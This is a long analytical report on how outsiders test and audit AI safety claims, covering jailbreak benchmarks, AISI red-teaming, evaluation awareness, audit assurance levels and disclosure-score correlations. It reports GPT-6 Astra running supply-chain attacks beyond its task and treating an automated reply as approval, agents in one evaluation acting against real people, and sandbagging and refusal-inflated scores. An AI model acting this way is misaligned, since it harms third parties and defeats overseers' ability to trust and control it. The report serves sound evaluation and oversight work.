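Real attempts are not independent, so the calculations can be wrong in either direction. If a model fails on one prompt in a hundred and always refuses the other 99, the average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats a single randomly chosen prompt a hundred times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who finds the prompt that works can reuse, sell or publish it. Attackers also learn from refusals, but a developer that notices the attempts may ban the account.

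The tester's attempts may also overlap. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and the model treats all the rewordings of an idea alike, the tester has really made only 30 attempts. The upper bound is then about 10%, not 1%. Readers can't tell which bound applies if a report gives the number of prompts but not how varied they are.

### HELM Safety and AIR-Bench

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same questions. When Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) came out, developers already reported fairly standard capability results, but not safety results. HELM Safety combines five older benchmarks. The table gives each one's size and the range of scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected in November 2025 for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The best possible score is 1.

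| Benchmark | Questions | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Refuse harmful requests, for example on cybercrime or chemical harm | 0.40–0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Respond safely to blunt requests about severe harms | 0.92–1.00 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Resist prompts from old conversations with human attackers | 0.96–1.00 |
| XSTest | 450 | Answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and refuse dangerous lookalikes | 0.95–0.99 |
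| BBQ | 999 | Answer multiple-choice questions about social groups without bias | 0.93–0.99 |

Only HarmBench separated the six models clearly. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40 on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98. Their averages across the suite were 0.84 and 0.98, because Grok 4 did almost as well as GPT-5 on the other four benchmarks. A reader who saw only the averages would miss most of the difference on harmful requests. Even a model that passes all 100 requests in Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* could still fail on about 3% of similar ones, by the 3/*n* rule.

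Benchmark names can also mislead. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains that HELM Safety sends each harmful request unaltered, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests. Grok 4 therefore got its score of 0.40 without anyone trying to trick it. HELM Safety also replaces live red teaming with a fixed test. According to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, it reuses transcripts of people attacking older models, so the attacks are not adapted to the model being tested.

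AIR-Bench covers a wider range of risks, and its scores varied more. In the November 2025 figures from the Future of Life Institute (2025), average scores for eight companies' models ran from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.93 for GPT-5. Most of the weaker models did worst on system and operational risks, which include attacks on computer systems. Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air all scored about 0.3 in that category, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Claude did better than GPT-5 on content safety, by 0.88 to 0.83.

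These scores can overrate a cautious model. AIR-Bench rewards refusals and, unlike FORTRESS, has no set of harmless requests, so a model can raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind.

### AILuminate, with and without an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, publishes the AILuminate family of tests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first comprehensive industry standard for assessing the risk of AI products. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 tested models and 59,624 prompts across 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation. Each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, rather than a percentage. The grade is based partly on comparison with a reference system.

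The grades in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* sound more reassuring than the rates behind them. Its charts mark the boundaries between grades at 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. If these are shares of unsafe responses, as their order suggests, a system graded Good responds unsafely to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts.

The jailbreak benchmark measures what MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety in normal use and under attack. Testers grade each system on ordinary hazardous prompts, then apply a range of attacks and grade it again on the same scale. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six fell by two, five of them from Good to Poor. No system got better than Good under attack, which implies that each gave unsafe responses at least 7.7% of the time.

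These results are evidence that a system that earns a good grade in normal use usually loses it under attack. But MLCommons identifies the systems only by number, so buyers and other outsiders can't use the results to choose between two developers. MLCommons had good reasons to be careful with a first version, and in June 2026 it still described the benchmark as a draft.

The newest of these scores, an index from Artificial Analysis, does name the models. It combines five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and an adversarial test developed by Artificial Analysis, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment. That makes the scores easier to defend but narrower than the name "Safety Index"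 suggests. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the list of risks the index draws on.

### Attackers who adapt

A person can respond to a refusal by trying a different approach, which a benchmark cannot do. AISI and Gray Swan therefore ran a public competition in which people attacked AI models in many situations. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives totals of 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, which appear to come from this competition. If each behaviour came from one attempt, the success rate was about 3.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 97%.

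The 3.4% is an average over many people and models, and it depends on how contestants behaved. A contestant who makes a thousand careless attempts lowers it, and one who repeats a working attack raises it. The finding that every model was vulnerable is more robust because it doesn't depend on the number of failed attempts.

AISI used attacks from the competition to check whether more capable models resist them better. It compared the models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the larger improvements to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. If he is right, a buyer can't assume that a developer's newest and most capable model is its best protected.

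AISI's own red team measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counts only if it draws out forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. By December 2025 the team had found such an attack for every system it had tested.

The time needed to break safeguards had risen sharply for some systems. The team compared two leading models released six months apart. They broke the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the later model's in more than seven hours, using a new one. Progress was uneven, though. Davies reports that the latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break, depending on the provider. Safeguards on models with downloadable weights took little time to break.

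A later result suggests that experts could still get past a leading product's safeguards within a working day. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse, because the earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, one of the most heavily defended areas.

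Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, so a team that has broken one company's safeguards may break the next company's faster. AISI also works with developers to stress-test their systems, so its testers are not always in the same position as an ordinary customer. These problems probably can't explain the difference between ten minutes and seven hours, but they could account for all of a difference between five hours and six.

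FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's results, because FAR.AI was looking for something easier to find, and its attackers were much less determined. It built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), deliberately held some attacks back. Its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker.

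None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on either model worked. By the 3/*n* rule, this suggests that at most about 0.3% of the attacks the same software could generate would work. The bound doesn't apply to an attack that someone invents after a week of study. FAR.AI knows only that breaking these models would cost more than $14,200, because its search ended without success.

### How a good score can mislead

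A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. Stanford AIMS gives that label to all five parts of HELM Safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the suite, and suggests that it may be too coarse to detect meaningful differences. A saturated test can still identify developers that fall short of the usual standard. Grok 4, for example, scored poorly on HarmBench.

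Another problem is that a safety score may mostly reflect general capability. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* describes a test that gives the model each question twice, once without enough context to answer it and once with enough. A model with better reading comprehension will score higher, whether or not its developer has worked on bias. Cisco (2026) cites reviews in which many safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with safety. Cisco sells AI security products and has a commercial reason to find existing tests inadequate, but readers can check this by comparing a safety ranking with a ranking of the same models on science or coding questions. If the two are nearly identical, the safety ranking probably adds little information.

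Many tests also stop after one message. Cisco compared attack success rates for single messages with those for longer conversations. The rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking based on single messages could therefore put models in the wrong order for a product used for long conversations. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) similarly found that results depended on the language, the evaluation method, and whether the model handled text or images.

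Public test prompts can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer trains the model to refuse them. This training isn't harmful in itself, but afterwards the score no longer predicts how the model will respond to a new request. Scale AI keeps about half of the FORTRESS prompts private for this reason. A tester with access to both halves can compare a model's scores on them, and a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on those prompts or similar ones.

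A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI studies a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test of its abilities, and reports limited evidence of it outside controlled environments. In a test of safeguards, a model might instead refuse more carefully because the prompt looks like a test. Blunt, isolated requests like those in SimpleSafetyTests are easy to recognise as tests.

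An outside tester can send a model the same request in a plain form and in a realistic one, with the typing errors and background of a real conversation, and compare the refusal rates. A lower rate for the realistic version would be only weak evidence that the model recognized the plain one as a test, since the realistic version may simply be more persuasive. The tester usually can't see the model's reasoning, and so can't tell which explanation is right. This problem is smaller for a separate filter, which applies the same rule to every message.

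Sometimes the tested version lacks a safeguard that the product has. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers is realistic for an attacker who downloads the weights, but it may underrate the safety of a company's hosted product, where a filter could catch what the model lets through. The AI Index likewise warns against comparing AILuminate's grades for systems with external filters to its grades for models without them. Testers can also deliberately remove a filter to see what the model does on its own, but they normally need the developer's help to do so.

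Finally, a developer can change its safeguards after the test. Davies's team reports the attacks it finds and helps companies fix the weaknesses, which may be gone by the time a result appears. A developer can also loosen a filter after customers complain about refusals, without changing the model's name. A test result should include the date of the test, and readers should trust it less with each update to the product.

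### Safeguards beyond a tester's reach

A model's answers do not show how its developer secures the weights or restricts internal use. Artificial Analysis lists model theft among the risks it may cover in future, but prompts cannot measure how well a developer guards its servers.

Outsiders can see a little more of how a developer handles suspicious accounts. AISI counts detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies use. If a developer bans a tester after 40 attempts, that is good evidence that it monitors accounts. If it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether monitoring failed or staff reviewed the account and recognised a researcher. Benchmarks rarely record whether testers were banned, so they may underrate a developer that stops attackers by banning them instead of refusing each request.

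### When a flawed test is enough

A developer with a bad result can point to any of these problems. FAR.AI argues that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure, but failing it means that people can break the model with techniques that rival models already withstand. This reasoning is sound because no number of refusals can prove that a safeguard blocks every request of some kind, but one confirmed successful attack disproves it, even if the prompts were old and unrepresentative.

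This reply works only for flaws that make a test easier to pass. Leaked questions and evaluation awareness both tend to raise a safety score, so a failure despite them is stronger evidence against the model. Mistaking harmless answers for dangerous ones and testing a model without the product's filter both lower the score, so a failure in those cases may not apply to the product. Before publishing a refutation, a tester should have an expert read the answers judged dangerous and repeat the attempts on the version that customers use.

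The developer must also have made a claim that a test can contradict. Hundreds of successful attacks wouldn't refute the statement that safeguards "substantially reduce" a risk. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so whether a model can be broken no longer distinguishes one developer from another. A claim about how much effort it takes to break the safeguards would be more useful. If a company said that its safeguards against hacking requests would hold for 20 hours of expert attack, a break in six hours would prove it wrong.

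## Checking claims with inside access

To check claims that they can't settle by prompting a model, outsiders need things a customer's account doesn't provide, such as an unreleased model, a version without its filter, or the company's records and staff. Unless a law requires the developer to provide these, outsiders get them only with its consent, so the developer helps decide what they see, how long they have and what they may publish.

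### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system it exposes. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access provides only part of what white-box access does. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

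*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' criticism that auditors of leading models have mostly had only black-box access.

Even an auditor with full access to the weights should use an ordinary customer account to check claims about the product as sold, such as a claim that a chatbot app refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent. Reading the safety policy or testing the weights isn't enough to verify such a claim, because customers get the model together with filters, hidden instructions and account checks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "configuration drift", in which an auditor tests one set-up while customers use another.

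Evaluators with access before release can check the claims behind the release decision, such as a claim that outside experts found no dangerous capability before the model went on sale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that later tests can't influence that decision, and that the safeguards and usage limits on a commercial version can hide what the model is able to do. Time also limits what evaluators can check. With more than 20 working days, the longest period on the paper's scale, they can design new tests and rerun strange results, but in less than a week they can do little more than run existing tests. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

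With the filters off, an evaluator can check a claim that the model itself lacks a dangerous skill. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network built to resist attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If OpenAI's safeguards had been on, AISI might have recorded blocked requests and learned little about the models' skill.

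The result doesn't show that a customer could do the same. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. The simulated company also had no security staff to respond to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

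A developer may also claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, which is a stronger claim than having trained the model to refuse. Evaluators can't reliably distinguish the two by prompting, since either can produce a refusal or an unhelpful answer. If they can retrain the model, they can see whether the knowledge comes back. In October 2026 AISI published a study of a related safeguard, the removal of hazardous data before training, in openly available protein models. It found that the method was effective but that the effect might not last through further training.

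Casper and colleagues add that white-box access allows more efficient attacks. An auditor can use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, instead of searching by trial and error. The developer can provide this access through an interface that lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights.

Checking whether a company followed its own rules requires access to its documents, logs and staff. Suppose its framework promises that a safety committee will approve every release. Minutes could show that the committee met, and interviews could reveal that it received the test results only an hour beforehand. Examining the model's weights would not uncover this. But examining a model can also uncover things that records and staff cannot, so a company that opens its records but withholds its models has given a different kind of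 access rather than a deeper one.

### Tests, reviews and audits

An outside body may examine how a model behaves, whether the developer's argument for the model's safety is sound, whether the developer follows its own policy, or how well it protects its computers. A good result on one of these provides little evidence about the others.

AISI, which the UK government funds, tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release, without the cyber classifiers that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people then install, in 29.2% of runs. The targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number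 of runs each that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, and a gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

AISI could not have obtained this result with a customer's account. It also used Astra's written reasoning. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This would have looked like an honest misunderstanding to anyone who saw only a log of Astra's actions.

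The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI says the main limitation is simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness. Results also depend on which simulation is used. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks and its predecessor, Sol, received 73. Astra looks safer than Sol in that simulation but more dangerous in AISI's test. AISI published its findings on 28 September, after the release.

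METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports, which is a different kind of check because the reviewer starts from the developer's argument. In an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report on sabotage risk from its models, with and without the passages it planned to redact (METR, 2025). METR asked for further evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance, which is useful to readers who can't see the redacted text.

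A second review followed in March 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that relies on donations, examined a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report dated 11 February and another that it received on 3 March, and published its views on both on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public material that includes five passages missing from a public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

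Such a review can expose a weak argument, but the developer has chosen the argument and much of the evidence. The developer may also improve the report during the review. For a review in May 2026, METR (2026) published its original and updated opinions, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can then see what the reviewer objected to, not only a corrected report and a favourable verdict.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies had no editorial control, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, so a company could in principle have hidden an embarrassing fact from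 the public.

In a compliance audit, the reviewer compares a company's conduct with its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. No developer appears to have published the full results of one. The policy grades from SaferAI and others would mean much more if somebody had checked that the companies follow their policies.

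Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outsiders to review its risk reports, with a section on how reviewers are chosen, what access they have and what they write. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing its board, to request a review and approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report.

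A security audit compares a company's protections with an information security standard. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A company normally pays an accredited certifier for this, and the public sees the certificate but not the detailed findings. The certificate is good evidence that the company manages security in an organised way, but it doesn't establish that the company could stop a well-funded government from stealing its model weights.

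Security testing can find flaws that a certificate wouldn't reveal. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to learn how the system was built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, it took over sessions about half the time. An attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites.

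OpenAI published that account itself, so it chose which details to include. The test also covered a product, and Brundage and colleagues warn against inferring from a well-defended product that the company's internal systems are equally secure.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

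| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internals; sample logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
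| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and internal processes, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL describes how confident an auditor is in the findings, not how good the safeguards are, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's security is terrible. A developer that advertised "an AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion would be telling customers only that the audit was fairly thorough.

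The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably makes the largest difference to a reader. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's internal tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers get. An AAL-2 audit can catch a company that is careless or publishes only its best results, but it can't reliably catch one that is lying.

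Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given some investment. METR's assessment of four companies has some of AAL-2's features, such as the use of non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't yet exist, and the paper's 2027 dates for them assume large investments.

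Charnock and colleagues use a confusingly similar scale, AL1 to AL3, for evaluators' access. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. A team could have AL3 access for two days and still be unable to give much assurance.

Homewood and colleagues suggest assessing compliance by turning the safety framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can check one by one. A promise to test every model before release might become a requirement for a test report dated before the launch and signed by the responsible manager. The reviewer would then examine a sample of releases. Suppose a company made 40 releases and skipped the test for four of them. A reviewer who picked ten at random would have a 30% chance of missing all four. The audit report should therefore give the verdict,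 the sample size and how the reviewer chose the sample.

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of such a review. In the cheapest, a large accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The review might help the company's managers, but the announcement would be nearly worthless as public evidence, because a company that failed could make the same one. In the middle version, the company also lets the reviewer interview staff, publishes the overall result every year and delays certain launches until it complies in a few key areas. That seems a more sensible minimum for a company that wants the review to count in its favour.

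### What laws and pledges require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and that the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They equate best practice with their AL1, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. A developer could apply AL1 to a much more capable new model, giving evaluators little beyond early access to the model's answers, and still call this appropriate.

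California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an audit. California's SB 813 provides for state-recognised verification bodies, and the state's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

A yearly audit would clearly improve on a voluntary one, but it could go out of date quickly. For example, AISI published results for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after each major release or serious incident, and having an audit's conclusions expire when the conditions they were based on change.

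The laws also differ in scope. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as addiction to AI. The EU code fully covers the first three areas and partly covers social harms. An auditor who checked only compliance with SB 53 could therefore overlook a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users.

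NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the White House accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could hire a firm to test one model for two weeks and plausibly claim to have kept the pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's first evaluators are from Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they would watch training, talk to staff and see how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. This access would let them check many claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with its own assessors. But Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal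 safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still took place inside the companies in November.

### Who pays and who publishes

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture could risk more than its evaluation fee by writing a harsh report. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture's staff may still do honest work, but a favourable report from them would carry less weight than the same report from a firm with no money at stake.

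Auditors of company accounts also take fees from the companies they audit, but in the US a public board inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. From AAL-3 upwards, they say someone other than the audited company should pay. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for them. However, the paper's proposals on payment would make business harder for some auditors.

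Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. The nonprofits would take no fee from Anthropic but would still depend on its goodwill, since an evaluator that offends a developer may not get access to the next model. Only a legal right to access would fully solve that problem.

Control over publication has been just as contentious. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

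Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications if they have worked with it before. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. That condition could apply to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, although Anthropic said the details were still under discussion. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

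Developers have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moves to a rival could take them along. But the same information may be both a trade secret and essential for judging a risk, as one of Reuters' sources explained. A workable compromise would let the developer remove technical details but not conclusions, and require the evaluator to state how each removal affects what a reader can infer. METR's opinion on Anthropic's redactions in 2025 comes close to this.

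The value of interviews also depends on how freely staff can speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In either case, some colleagues may now be more guarded with an auditor. An audit contract could reduce this problem by listing what employees may tell the auditor and protecting those who share it.

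### Security, skills and standards

More access creates more ways for information to leak. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, or misuse a version without safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Testing can also do damage. In 2026, AISI declared a security incident after agents in one of its evaluations took action against real people and organisations.

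A developer can address these risks by controlling access rather than refusing it. An auditor can work on the developer's premises, on a monitored computer, and see only the files needed for the task. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though Brundage and colleagues say the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. The risk also depends on the type of check, since a reviewer can read a safety committee's minutes without access to the model's weights.

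The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that the whole industry suddenly wants to rely on. METR alone has reviewed Anthropic's reports, assessed four companies and taken on investigations of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. One measure under discussion, according to Reuters, would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make the shortage worse.

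Accounting firms have many staff who can check whether a company followed a procedure, but few who can tell whether a model is hiding a skill. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluation organisation. Cost is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, while an AAL-2 audit costs roughly $1 million.

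Even skilled auditors have no agreed standard for most of what they examine. They can use ISO 27001 for information security, but in a compliance review they can only measure a company against its own framework, and a company can comply perfectly with a lax one. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if everyone followed it, and a reader needs a favourable answer on both.

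The science behind the tests is also unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which a model is tested. An auditor can still confirm narrower facts, such as whether a filter was running on a given day. Early standards are modest. AEF-1, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but the parties still have to agree on what is sufficient.

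## Checking disclosure scores against tests and incidents

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, enough for a rough check of whether developers that disclose more about their safeguards also have safeguards that test better. If they did, a buyer could use a disclosure score instead of paying for tests. Disclosure scores agree fairly well with the grades from the AI Safety Index's expert panel, but much less well with the test results that the panel saw.

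### A rank correlation for eight companies

The transparency index's five Model Mitigations indicators are a reasonable measure of disclosure about safeguards. The obvious safety measure to compare them with is the AI Safety Index's Current Harms grade, because that domain contains the benchmarks.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if neither helps to predict the other. Companies with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy together. The table uses the percentages from Wan and colleagues and the grades from the Future of Life Institute.

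| Company | Model Mitigations | Rank | Current Harms grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 1.5 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | 80% | 1.5 | C | 2.5 |
| Google | 40% | 3 | C | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 4.5 | D- | 5.5 |
| Mistral | 20% | 4.5 | F | 7.5 |
| Alibaba | 0% | 7 | C- | 4 |
| Meta | 0% | 7 | D- | 5.5 |
| xAI | 0% | 7 | F | 7.5 |

Subtracting the average rank of 4.5 from every rank, multiplying each company's two differences together and adding up the products gives 28.25. Dividing that by the square root of 39 × 40.5, where the two numbers are the sums of the squared differences in each column, gives a correlation of 0.71. A common shortcut formula that ignores ties gives 0.73.

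Eight companies are too few for a correlation of 0.71 to be strong evidence of a relationship. There are 1,680 distinct ways to distribute these disclosure scores among the companies, and 100 of them give a correlation at least this far from zero, so chance alone would produce one about 6% of the time. The result also depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which are at or near the top of both columns. Without them, the correlation among the other six is 0.32.

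### Replacing the grade with test results

The Current Harms grade depends on much more than tests. Lawsuits and other incidents lower it, and Cumming said incidents involving ChatGPT were a significant reason for a general fall in the winter 2025 grades. Disclosure can also raise the grade. In the summer edition, reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud in this domain for "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", so the grade partly reflects what the transparency index measures.

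The next table therefore compares disclosure scores with results from each of the four benchmark suites separately. It leaves out Meta, which has no benchmark results, and reverses the scores from the Center for AI Safety dashboard, where lower is better. The last column uses each company's whole transparency score instead of its points for safeguards.

| Compared with | Model Mitigations | Whole transparency score |
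|---|---|---|
| Current Harms grade | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TrustLLM | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| HELM Safety | 0.12 | 0.31 |

With seven companies, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the benchmark correlations comes close. They are all positive, which is weak evidence of a real relationship. Four independent results would be stronger evidence, but these suites test the same few companies and overlap in what they measure.

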